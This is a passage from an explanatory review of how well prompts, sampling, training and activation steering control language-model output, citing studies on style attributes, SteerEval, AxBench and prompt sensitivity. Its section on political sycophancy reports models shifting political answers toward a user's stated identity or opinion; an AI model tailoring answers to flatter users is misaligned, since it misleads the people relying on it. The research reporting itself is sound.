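The median steering error of Llama-3.3-70B was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for levels picked at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. A rewrite would get an error of 0.452 if it missed each of the four attributes by about 0.23, which is 2.3 school grades for reading difficulty and more than 300 words for length. Random levels are a weak baseline, since a model that stays near the source text avoids the largest misses.

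Llama-3.3-70B had a median orthogonality of 0.718, the best of any model that answered only once. Its typical rewrite still moved the text about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Larger models did better mostly on miscalibration, where the median was 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Reading difficulty and formality tended to move together. When prompted only to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B often made it more formal as well. Its median error was 0.404 on prompts to move both attributes in the same direction and 0.535 on prompts to move them in opposite directions, such as making a safety notice more formal but easier to read.

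One prompt asked Llama-3.1-8B to make a Reddit post about a goodbye party more formal and easier to read. The model changed "past midnight" to "subsequent to the stroke of midnight" and continued in that style. The post became much more formal, but its reading level rose from grade 6.0 to grade 13.2.

### Changing the wording of the request

Chang and colleagues tried several other ways to word the requests on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the degree of change on a scale from 1 to 10, had the model propose edits before rewriting, or added concrete instructions, such as to use fewer contractions. They also tested prompts with and without the instruction to change nothing else.

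More detailed prompts brought the amount of change somewhat closer to what was requested. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the team added concrete instructions and dropped the order to change nothing else. Orthogonality fell slightly under some prompts but stayed high under all of them.

Telling the model to change nothing else slightly reduced side effects but increased miscalibration. A model that edits more cautiously probably also makes less of the requested change.

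Concrete instructions can cause their own side effects. In one example from the paper, a prompt for a longer, more formal text with less diverse language included a suggestion to combine short sentences into longer, more complex ones. That would make the text longer and perhaps more formal, but it would also raise the reading grade, which was supposed to stay the same.

"Change nothing else" also gives a model little guidance, because the model has to notice for itself that its formal draft has become harder to read. Naming the attribute at risk may help more. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* on eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They asked for replies in one of 13 styles, such as "friendly" or "expert", and had an LLM judge compare each reply with a neutral one of about the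 same length.

Prompting for a "friendly" style made six of the eight models' replies less professional in everyday conversations. Across all pairs of different styles, 59.1% of the judge's preferences differed from an even split by at least 10 percentage points. Many of these shifts are welcome. For example, an expert reply should usually also be more informative.

The team then picked a strong and less expected side effect for each model in each of two kinds of conversation, and named the affected quality in the prompt, as in "Please be friendly but professional". On average, the reply's win rate on that quality moved 28.5 points in the desired direction. With Gemma 4 31B, for example, friendly replies beat neutral ones on professionalism 16% of the time before the addition and 61% after it. The average win rate on the main style fell by 13.5 points, much as a request for persuasion weakened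 control over humour.

An operator can therefore correct a known side effect, but the prompt then achieves somewhat less of its original aim. The operator also has to find the side effect first, and the extra words may cause another.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

When software picks tokens partly at random, an operator can also send the same prompt N times and keep the best answer, a method called best-of-N sampling. Chang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and kept the answer with the lowest steering error.

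With four attempts, the median error of this small model fell to 0.404, better than GPT-4.1's with one. Median orthogonality fell to 0.673, also better than any model's with a single attempt. Each further doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts, which is five more doublings, cannot have brought it below about 0.25.

The model and prompt stay the same across all 128 attempts, so the model could already write any good answer among them, but was unlikely to do so on a single attempt. If one answer in 50 is close enough to the goal, a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time, while at least one of 128 attempts succeeds about 92% of the time. A single attempt's low success rate therefore partly reflects chance rather than the model's inability to write a good answer.

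The method multiplies the computation needed, and it requires a score that a program can calculate for every answer. The bicycle shop could use it to get a repair guide at a grade 8 reading level, but there is no formula for whether an email sounds like Sam from the repair counter. Choosing by formula can also favour answers that satisfy the formula in odd ways.

### Training the model to hit the target

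If good answers exist but are rare, training might make them common. The team used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This goes beyond prompting, but it gives an idea of how much room for improvement a prompt leaves.

They trained and tested Llama-3.1-8B on a simpler task with only two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, where each prompt asked for a change in one of them. Because each prompt requested only one change, orthogonality in this test measures only side effects on the other attribute, not whether several requested changes were in the right proportion. The figures are averages over 1,024 requests about new texts.

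| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one answer | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

A model that returned every text unchanged would have a miscalibration of 1, so the untrained model did hardly better than that on average. It copied the source text in 13.2% of cases. Copying causes no side effects, which helps explain the low orthogonality in the first row.

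Training the model to reduce steering error brought the average error well below that of the best of 128 attempts and stopped the copying. Orthogonality did not improve. The trained model changed the texts more, so a similar orthogonality probably means larger unrequested changes than before.

The last two rows show why both parts of the error matter. Rewarding the right amount of change more than doubled orthogonality, while rewarding only the absence of side effects made the amount of change much less accurate.

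Chang and colleagues also report that training nearly closed the gap between requests that moved the two attributes in the same direction and requests that moved them in opposite directions. The gap closed mainly because orthogonality worsened on the easier, same-direction requests, rising from 0.216 to 0.322. On opposite-direction requests, it improved only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317.

### People aiming for an output the model has produced

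Best-of-N sampling uses a program to recognise a good answer. People have to judge an answer themselves and reword the prompt. Vafa and colleagues divide the shortfall between the best imaginable output and the one a person gets into two parts:

total shortfall = (best imaginable − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the person gets).

They call the first part the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. To measure only the second, they had a model produce an output and then asked people to get the same model to produce it again. Because the model had already written the text, no failure could be due to its inability to write it.

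For language models, the outputs were news headlines that the model had rewritten in a particular style. The study covered five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 62 participants and 118 target headlines. Participants saw the original headline and the target, and had five attempts to write instructions that would turn the original into the target. To stop them from dictating the answer, the team banned words that appeared in the target but not in the original.

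Other people then rated the results and were very satisfied only 17% of the time. The average rating was 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 4, about halfway between "somewhat unsatisfied" and "somewhat satisfied". Practice didn't help either, as raters found the last attempt closer to the target than the first in 47% of comparisons, when 50% would mean no progress.

One target described the son of the actor James Gandolfini and ended with "A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant first asked for the tone of a sceptical scientific article and got a quite close headline that included "Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination". By the fifth attempt, the instructions were much longer and the headline contained neither phrase. Each new instruction seems to have changed parts that were already right.

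The ban on words makes the task harder than most everyday prompting. It also weakens the guarantee that a permitted prompt can produce the target, because the model wrote the target in response to a different prompt, and there may be no permitted wording that makes it likely. Still, the experiment imitates a common situation fairly well, because people often know the effect they want but don't have the words for it.

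In a larger experiment on image models by the same team, a language model reworded each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the images. With as many attempts as the person had, it achieved 52% of the person's improvement. Much of the benefit of rewording may therefore come from luck over several tries, as in best-of-N sampling.

### Whether the formulas measure what readers notice

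Flesch–Kincaid is calculated from syllable counts and sentence lengths, and does not measure how clear a text is. In one test, Chang and colleagues asked their trained model to make a news article about a talent-show judge much more informal. The new version was full of words such as "like" and "totally", and its formality score fell from 56.7 to 39.4. But its reading level rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6, because the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33. Few readers would find the chatty version almost three grades harder, so this side effect is largely a product of the formula.

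The team checked the formulas against an LLM judge, which compared each source text with its rewrite. The two agreed on which was longer in 84% of cases, on reading difficulty and formality in 73%, and on lexical diversity in 67%, where chance would give 50%. The judge was the small Llama-3.1-8B, and its disagreement with exact length counts suggests that some of the mismatches were due to its errors, although it was asked which text was more "verbose", which is not quite the same as longer. The formulas clearly measure something related to the judge's assessments, but they are weak evidence about any single text.

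Cho and colleagues used an LLM judge instead of formulas and still found many side effects. LLM judges have biases of their own, but these are unlikely to match those of a formula that counts syllables.

Another objection is that difficult texts are usually more formal, so a model that changes both difficulty and formality may be doing what most people would expect. Someone who asks for a more academic essay probably wants both, and Cho and colleagues say that their scores do not establish whether a side effect is harmful or unwanted. The objection is less convincing when the prompt explicitly tells the model to change nothing else, or asks for the two attributes to move in opposite directions.

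Some combinations of target values may also be impossible. Chang and colleagues kept each attribute within its normal range but did not check that a text could have all four target values at once, so part of the remaining error may be unavoidable. A more formal text need not be harder to read, though. The trained model made the post about the goodbye party more formal and slightly easier to read, at grade 5.8, by using nouns for events and keeping its sentences short.

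Correlations in ordinary text do not explain everything either. The team analysed the best-of-128 answers from Llama-3.1-8B and removed the changes that the source text and the instruction could predict. In the changes that remained, several attributes that rose together in the source texts tended to move in opposite directions. The team took this as a sign that the model adds correlations of its own, but described the analysis as small and preliminary.

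### Newer models and measured feedback

The newest models in the main test date from 2025, and later models may do better. The evidence so far suggests that a single prompt often misses a numerical target. *RephQA* (2025) told models to answer health questions at reading levels of grades 6, 9, 12 and 15. The models moved the reading level in the right direction but missed the requested grades.

Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, asked three newer models for passages on topics such as marine ecosystems at one of five levels of difficulty. Each level was a range of school grades, mostly two grades wide, and the score was the average of four readability formulas. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash produced passages within the requested range in 31.6% of cases, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 21.1%, but with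 only 38 passages per model, these differences mean little. All three are fast, cheaper models, so the results may understate what the largest current models can do.

Control also works better for some attributes than for others. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemma 3-4B was poorly calibrated for formality but almost perfect when asked for a text of a set length up to ten. They also found that when the prompt gave the requested formality and, as feedback, the level the model had just produced, the next answer often went too far the other way.

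Zhou and colleagues got much better results from feedback by giving the model less to do. Their program measured each passage and asked the model to replace words, restructure sentences or do both. It kept an edit only if the passage moved closer to the target and retained enough of the source's names, numbers and keywords. Within five rounds, between 92.5% and 98.8% of passages reached the target range, depending on the model. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, argue for this approach more broadly, on the grounds that engineers have long controlled aircraft and power grids by measuring a few quantities and correcting them as the system runs.

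The comparison with a single prompt is inexact because the program started from existing passages, while the single prompts asked for new ones. But GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast were used in both tests, and the difference is so large that the starting point probably doesn't explain all of it. The models could evidently produce passages in the right range when an external process kept measuring their output and rejecting the misses.

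The program used the same formulas to choose edits and to count successes, so a passage that scored at grade 8 may still confuse a reader at that level. Its content check could detect a missing name or number, but not a sentence that got the facts wrong while keeping the same names and numbers.

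## From a general aim to exact wording

A prompt can set a precise target by giving a number, such as a school grade, or by naming words that must appear in the reply. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark, SteerEval, to test how well different methods control a model as the target narrows from a general aim to exact wording.

### One target at three levels

SteerEval covers personality, sentiment and language features. In each domain, it has targets at three levels of specificity.

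| Level | Personality | Sentiment | Language features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to express | Autonomy | High enthusiasm | More redundancy |
| How to express it | Self-directed choice | Celebratory emphasis | Immediate paraphrase |
| Exact wording | "self-authored" | "hooray" | "(i.e.," |

In an invented example, someone asks a model how it would plan a long bike ride. At the broadest level, the reply only has to express autonomy, so many replies would work, such as "I'd rather work it out on my own." At the middle level, it must express autonomy through the model's own choices, as in "I'd compare three routes and pick one myself." At the exact level, it must contain the word "self-authored", as in "I'd follow a self-authored route." The reply "I'd ask my coach for one of her self-authored routes" would also pass at this level, although it expresses dependence.

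Each level of each domain has eight targets, or 72 in all, and each target has 30 test questions. A language model wrote the questions, and people reviewed the data. The team also had the model rewrite each question to elicit something other than the target. If the target was pride, for example, a question about how someone had achieved success might become one about who had helped, which would normally elicit gratitude. This made a model less likely to hit the target without steering.

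Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used a prompt without examples, a prompt with three examples, and three kinds of activation steering:

- DiffMean is the common recipe, which uses the difference between two average activations.
- PCA uses the main direction in which the activations vary.
- RePS trains a direction on pairs of answers, one that fits the target and one that does the opposite.

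For each target, the activation methods had 70 training questions available, and the team chose a separate steering strength. The prompt without examples had neither advantage.

GPT-4.1-mini then scored every reply from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the target (C), how well it kept to the user's question (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

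A harmonic mean is low if any one of the three scores is low. A reply with scores of 4, 4 and 1 gets 2 overall, although its ordinary average is 3. A method therefore gains little by filling a reply with "hooray" if the text no longer answers the question.

### Scores at each level

On Gemma, prompts scored about 3.0 at all three levels. Between the broadest level and the exact one, scores fell from 1.67 to 0.05 for PCA, from 2.76 to 0.07 for DiffMean and from 2.94 to 1.72 for RePS. These averages appear to include a fourth domain, reasoning patterns, which the team built separately, but the trend is the same without it.

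Gemma with no steering also scored below 0.1 at the exact level, so PCA and DiffMean achieved essentially nothing there. For 18 of the 24 exact targets in the three main domains, the best DiffMean strength found was 1, the lowest selected for any target. Stronger steering presumably damaged the text without producing the required wording.

The other two models show a similar contrast. The table averages the published scores over the three main domains. It leaves out PCA, which did worse than DiffMean at every level.

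| Model | Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No steering | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| | Prompt, no examples | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| | Prompt, three examples | 3.08 | 3.36 | 3.27 |
| | DiffMean | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| | RePS | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No steering | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| | Prompt, no examples | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
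| | Prompt, three examples | 3.33 | 3.50 | 3.21 |
| | DiffMean | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 |
| | RePS | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 |

Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that control "often degrades at finer-grained levels", which describes activation steering much better than prompting. When prompted without examples, Qwen scored higher on exact wording than on general aims. The improvement over no steering was also larger for exact wording, at about 3.1 points compared with 1.9, because the required words almost never appeared by chance.

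The clearest exception is Llama on language features. Without examples, it scored only 2.10 at the exact level. Its replies averaged 3.99 out of 4 for keeping to the question but 1.89 for the target, so they often answered the question but left out the required feature. Adding three examples raised the overall score to 3.15.

Examples generally helped more with broad targets than with exact ones. Averaged over the three models, three examples raised the score by about 0.3 points at each of the two broader levels and by 0.2 at the exact level. More than half of the 0.2 gain came from Llama's language features. On Gemma, examples lowered the score for exact sentiment targets from 2.99 to 2.71. Xu and colleagues also tried up to 16 examples on some targets. A few examples brought most of the benefit for broader targets, while additional examples often helped less with exact targets and could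 do harm. An example can clarify what "autonomy" means, but "include the word hooray" is already clear, and an example adds other wording that the model may copy.

Activation steering did about as well as prompting on general aims. For Gemma's broad personality targets, the steering method DiffMean scored 3.10 overall, and the prompt without examples scored 2.99. DiffMean's responses expressed the target more strongly (3.16 versus 2.57) but kept less closely to the question (3.28 versus 3.83).

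The scores are less informative about how often the exact wording appeared. Under the judge's instructions, a target gets a 4 only if it is the central focus of the reply, and a 2 if it is only a minor detail. A reply that used "hooray" once in passing could therefore get a 2 for the target and, with perfect marks for the rest, an overall score of 3. An average of about 3 might mean that nearly every reply contained the word, or that some replies were full of it and others left it out. A text search would have settled this for many of the targets. The judge's scores did correlate strongly with people's, at 0.96 for exact wording and 0.81 for the broadest targets.

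### Why a prompt is good at producing a required word

When a prompt asks for a particular word, that word is in the model's context, so the model can copy it and use it where it fits. Instruction tuning probably included many similar requests. A steering vector contains no instruction to use a word once, and common methods add the same vector at every token.

If steering gave "hooray" a 1% chance of appearing at each of 100 positions in a reply, about 37% of replies would not contain the word and 26% would contain it more than once. If stronger steering raised the chance to 3%, only 5% of replies would lack the word, but the average reply would contain it three times. Real probabilities vary by position, but the example shows why it is hard to find one strength that produces a word exactly once.

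*Steer Like the LLM* gives some evidence that prompts work more selectively. It took replies a model had written under a steering instruction and compared the model's activations on them with and without that instruction. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

The paper's own steering method imitates this. It changes an activation a to

a′ = a + α × max(0, w·a + b) × z,

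where z is the direction of the trait and α the overall strength. The learned values w and b determine how hard to push at the current token. If w·a + b is negative, the method leaves that token alone.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 targets and counted a success when the reply was coherent and showed the target. Across all the steering strengths they tried, success rates were 7–15% for surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, and 13–30% for broader behaviours, such as giving a warning or speaking as a caring peer. Capital letters require the same change throughout the reply, so the difficulty there cannot be one of timing. A single direction may capture such features poorly. The study did not test prompts, but its results support the finding that activation steering is weaker on exact form than on general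 aims.

A single vector also can't convey some details of an instruction. It can make a model divide its reply into sections, for example, but can't specify how many, whereas a prompt can. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of format instructions when prompted, compared with 71.9% under the best activation method. But five of the 12 instruction types contained details like the number of sections. Without those types, one version of the paper's new method did better than prompting on three of four models. Prompting's advantage on format instructions therefore depends partly on which instructions a test includes.

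### Specificity and degree

A prompt can get a model to include the word "self-authored", but the word does not determine how independent the reply sounds. One reply might use it in a mild remark and another in a tirade against all advice. Success with exact words is therefore weak evidence that a prompt can control how strongly a reply expresses a quality. Models of about the same size often did poorly when they had to match a numbered level of formality.

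Activation steering is bad at producing exact words but easy to adjust in small steps, which is nearly the opposite of prompting. When Xu and colleagues increased the steering strength, the target became more prominent, but the overall score peaked at a moderate strength because stronger steering made the replies less fluent and less relevant.

The difference between broad and exact targets may also help explain why editing activations reduced bias in hiring decisions while instructions left much of it in place. Race or gender influences the whole assessment, so a prompt can't remove that influence by requiring or forbidding a particular word.

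### AxBench and the methods that overtook prompting

An earlier large comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), also favoured prompts. The team tested 500 targets on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each target, a language model wrote a steering prompt, which the team placed before ordinary user instructions. They scored replies with the same kind of harmonic mean as SteerEval, but from 0 to 2.

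Prompting averaged 0.894. The best activation method, the team's own, averaged 0.543, and DiffMean averaged 0.239. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features that people can try to label, reached only 0.165. Prompting also beat several forms of retraining, the best of which averaged 0.741.

AxBench took its targets from labels for such features, and many are narrow, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems". Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why prompting did better, since activation steering is weakest on specific targets. Poor labels may also have contributed. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used tagged online forum posts, on topics from cooking to law, to help label features. They got much better steering from sparse autoencoders, though still not quite as good as prompting. They remark that prompting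 can seem an unfair standard because developers train models to follow instructions. That concern matters to researchers who want to understand activations, but an operator only needs to know which method works.

By 2026, some activation methods had overtaken prompting on some targets. All the figures in this table are for Gemma-2-9B.

| Source | Targets | Prompting | Best activation method |
|---|---|---|---|
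| Wu and colleagues | AxBench (0–2) | 1.075 | 0.630 |
| *Steer Like the LLM* | AxBench (0–2) | 1.075 | 1.120 |
| Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | AxBench, 50 targets (0–2) | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| Xenos and colleagues | Five personality traits (0–100) | 70.4 | 82.4 |
| Xenos and colleagues | Emotions (0–100) | 76.7 | 89.4 |

The method in *Steer Like the LLM* outscores prompting on AxBench. Its lead was wider on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, at 0.871 to 0.731, but its replies on that model were noticeably less relevant to the user's question. The method is trained to imitate a prompt, so it also requires a prompt that already works.

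Xenos and colleagues compute their steering vectors without training. They take the difference between the average activations for the target concept and the average across all the concepts in their data, then keep only the directions in which activations vary a lot for the target and little for the other concepts. This removes accidental differences, such as those that arise when most of the sample texts for "cheerful" happen to be about holidays. In a test where about 90% of the samples came from one group of topics, the score fell by 46% without this step and by 12% with it.

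Their results fit the pattern in SteerEval, with activation steering working better on broad traits and prompting working better on AxBench's narrower ones. But they tuned the steering method separately for each target and compared it with a short, standard instruction to focus on the concept. A more carefully written prompt might have narrowed the gap on personality and emotions.

Side effects can also change which method looks best. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the two Gemma models and measured changes in knowledge, mathematics, refusals and bias as well as in the target. Every activation method that expressed the target more strongly than a prompt written by a language model also caused larger side effects overall. On Gemma-2-9B, the method from *Steer Like the LLM* raised expression of the target by 1.30 points out of 2, but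 the other measures worsened by an average of 0.12 after rescaling. Whether that is too much depends on the use. A shop that wants cheerful emails may not care if the model gets worse at mathematics, but would care if it began to refuse harmless questions.

### Longer conversations, several targets and larger models

SteerEval tests one reply at a time, but a prompt's effect can fade as a conversation grows. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B through conversations of 20 turns on five AxBench targets. The share of replies that were fluent and showed the target fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 93% to 80% with their activation method. A likely reason is that the instruction becomes a smaller part of the text with every turn, whereas the steering vector acts on each new token with the same strength. But other activation methods did far worse than the system prompt. DiffMean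 started at 36% and ended at 10%, partly because the model got stuck repeating itself.

SteerEval also sets only one target at a time. A company might want replies that sound enthusiastic, avoid repetition and contain a legal notice word for word, all at the same time. Requests for humour and persuasion interfered with each other, but it is unclear whether other requests would interfere with a required sentence in the same way. A required sentence may well be more robust, since the model can copy it whatever the tone of the rest of the reply.

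None of these comparisons included a model with more than nine billion weights. In AxBench, prompting's average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the best activation method's score fell from 0.57 to 0.52. If that trend continues, the largest models will follow exact wording more reliably than the scores here suggest. Most operators can't use activation methods on those models anyway, because they have no access to the activations.

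## Why the same instruction works on some queries and not others

SteerEval and AxBench report averages over many questions, but an operator also needs to know why an instruction that works well on average fails on a particular query. The reason may be the model's baseline behavior on that query, the query's content, other text in the prompt, or an instruction that leaves too much for the model to work out.

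### Measured causes and likely ones

An instruction has little visible effect when the model was already going to behave as requested, or was almost certain not to. This helps explain why a more permissive system prompt mainly changes answers near the refusal boundary, and why right-wing personas moved left-of-centre models further than left-wing ones. However, most of the evidence compares queries or traits that differ in other ways besides their baselines.

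The words in a query can counteract the instruction. The most direct evidence is Xue and colleagues' experiment with refusal triggers. Candidates' names had a similar effect in hiring.

Karvonen and Marks measured the effect of competing context by adding a company's details while keeping their anti-bias instructions the same. Any explanation of why a description of company culture widens the gaps is still a guess. The evidence that hostile threads contributed to Grok's antisemitic posts is weaker, because it comes mainly from xAI's own tests.

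An instruction that names a behaviour ("use the customer's first name") should work more consistently across queries than one that names an aim ("be friendly"), because the model has less to work out for each one. The evidence for this is limited. Chang and colleagues reduced miscalibration by adding concrete instructions to a general request, but they also removed an instruction to change nothing else, so the effect of the concrete instructions can't be isolated. SteerEval compared broad targets with exact ones, not two ways of asking for the same thing.

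### Prompts as evidence that shifts the odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an account that puts the baseline and the prompt on one scale. They treat the prompt as evidence about which behaviour fits the text. As in Wolf and colleagues' theory, evidence multiplies the odds of a behaviour, which means that it adds to the log-odds:

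log-odds with the prompt = log-odds at baseline + weight of the evidence.

Suppose the bicycle shop adds an instruction with a weight of 2, which multiplies the odds of an informal reply by about 7.4. The table shows the effect on three invented emails.

| Customer's email | Chance of an informal reply at baseline | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Formal complaint from a solicitor | 0.02 | 0.13 |
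| Question about opening hours | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Chatty thank-you note | 0.95 | 0.99 |

This is an illustration rather than a measured law, because it assumes that the instruction has the same weight for every query. If it does, the instruction can make an informal reply to the solicitor more likely without changing the reply actually given. Another instruction with the same weight would raise the chance of an informal reply from 0.13 to 0.53.

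Bigelow and colleagues tested the account with few-shot examples, not instructions. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, each about a different persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether the model would say a certain statement, and "yes" fitted the persona for half of them. The researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 questions with answers that fitted the persona, then measured how likely it was to answer a new question in the same way. They also steered its activations towards or away from the persona. Their formula is

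log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am.

Here b is the baseline log-odds, N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. The constant γ scales the effect of the examples, α sets how quickly the effect of additional examples shrinks, and a scales the effect of steering.

With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and no steering, the log-odds are −4 + √N. The chance of an answer that fits the persona is about 5% after one example, 12% after four, 50% after 16, 88% after 36 and 98% after 64. The behaviour changes little at first, then quickly, then little again. Steering towards the persona moves the whole curve, so the model needs fewer examples to reach the same probability.

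The researchers estimated the constants from some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples it took for the persona's answer to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

These are strong results, though a flexible S-shaped curve would probably fit most gradual changes from one behaviour to another. The formula also describes averages over many contexts. Suppose one question has b = −2 and another b = −6, with the other values as before. After 16 examples, the model gives the persona's answer 88% of the time to the first question and 12% of the time to the second, so the 50% average is far from both. The fit therefore doesn't establish that examples have equal weight for every question.

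It is also unclear how far the account applies to instructions. An instruction such as "Be slightly less formal" has no obvious equivalent of N, the number of examples. Each persona involved a simple choice between two behaviours, while a real instruction may affect several things at once. The assumption of equal weight also fails in at least one case, since adding a company's details to the prompt widened the race gap in hiring by more than the change in acceptance rates could explain.

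### Variation left after persona and user

The topic can affect a model's political answers more than the persona does. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 policy dilemmas and a short news item about each. They asked models to comment on the news, and LLM judges scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). In one part of the study, they used the system prompt to give each of five models three political personas, and varied whether the user stated a political identity or an opinion.

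The system persona explained 11% to 25% of the variance in the scores, depending on the model. The persona, the user's identity and opinion, and combinations of these left 58% to 66% of the variance unexplained, which the researchers attribute to differences between items.

The percentages alone don't show that the persona worked well on some topics and badly on others. In the invented scores below, the persona explains exactly half of the variance for each model.

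| Model | Topic | Left-wing persona | Right-wing persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Housing | −4 | 0 |
| A | Energy | 0 | +4 |
| B | Housing | −4 | +4 |
| B | Energy | 0 | 0 |

Changing the persona moves model A's score by four points on both topics, but moves model B's by eight points on housing and not at all on energy. Only model B responds inconsistently, yet half of the variance is unexplained in both cases. In the real study, the unexplained variance also includes judging errors. The 58–66% figure is therefore good evidence that the topic strongly affects an answer's score, but weaker evidence that it changes how well a persona works.

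The study's other results partly fit the evidence account. When a user gave both an identity and an opinion, the answer moved by 3.8 to 7.1 points on average, depending on the model, while the separate effects added up to 6.6 to 10.5 points. Evidence that adds up in log-odds can have a combined effect smaller than this sum on a limited scale, because it moves an answer less when the answer is already near one end.

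But some cues moved answers in the wrong direction. Kimi K2.5 leaned left when the user expressed a right-wing opinion and right when the user expressed a left-wing one. Six of the 13 models tested without a persona moved less to the right for the most conservative type of user than for a slightly less conservative one. In those cases, the models tended to analyse the news from a distance instead of speaking from the user's point of view. A description can suggest more than one behaviour, and strengthening it may make one that its writer did not intend more likely.

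### Changes in wording and format

An instruction's effect can depend on details that seem irrelevant to its meaning. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tested 12 models on 2,016 BBQ questions about gender. They used nine formats, which differed in the task instruction and in whether the answer options had capital or small letters. Without examples in the prompt, between 52% and 99% of the questions got a different answer in at least one format, depending on the model. With four examples, the range was 10% to 76%.

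They also tried 12 debiasing prompts in each format. On MPT-7B-Instruct, the prompts' effects on bias correlated positively between some formats and negatively between others, so a prompt that helped most in one format could help least in another. But on average the best and worst of these prompts differed by less than one point out of 100 on that model, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

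The models in this study were weak by current standards. Many got only about a third of the questions right, the same as guessing among three options, and a guess can easily change with the format. Stable answers were not always accurate either. Once it had examples, OPT-13B changed its answer to only 10% of the questions, but it still did no better than guessing.

A later paper, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), attributes much of this sensitivity to how answers are scored. It tested seven models on the same questions in 12 wordings. When Gemma-2 was scored by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judge scored its written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

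Individual answers were less stable than the averages. People checked the answers to 300 questions from six tests, and only 73% of the questions were either answered correctly under all 12 wordings or answered incorrectly under all 12. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the changes. Hua and colleagues regard 73% as a sign of stability. That is reasonable for comparing models, but an operator might worry about the other 27%, especially if one wrong answer could do harm.

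More capable models are still sensitive to small changes in a prompt. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice tests without changing their correct answers. Among word-level changes, such as typing errors and split words, the most harmful kind lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. The most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4 points for Claude but 5.7 for GPT-5. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in these tests, so it might do better with its usual settings. Operators can't correct the spelling in customers' emails, even if they correct it in their own system prompts.

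Romanou and colleagues divided the variance in whether answers were correct into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

Variance between versions of the same question made up more than 25% of the total for the commercial models and about half for most open-weight ones. The proportion of questions whose results changed can be smaller than these shares. Suppose a model always answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 10 right in half of their versions. The variance within questions is then 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 and the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, so the share is about 20%, although only 10% of the questions are unstable. The published shares are also upper limits on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each version only once and could not separate that effect from chance.

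Models' answers to opinion questions are similarly sensitive to the wording of the system prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models on ten questions about values with 30 system prompts. All 30 told the model to answer as a human being, but they varied in tone and in phrases such as "average person". The researchers placed the answers on a map that arranges countries by their residents' values. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B's answers by up to 2.41 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B's by at most 0.11.

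A question can also work reliably for most models but not for all of them. Asked to rate how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, most models gave ratings that varied fairly little with wording and chance compared with the differences between models. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.23 across the prompts.

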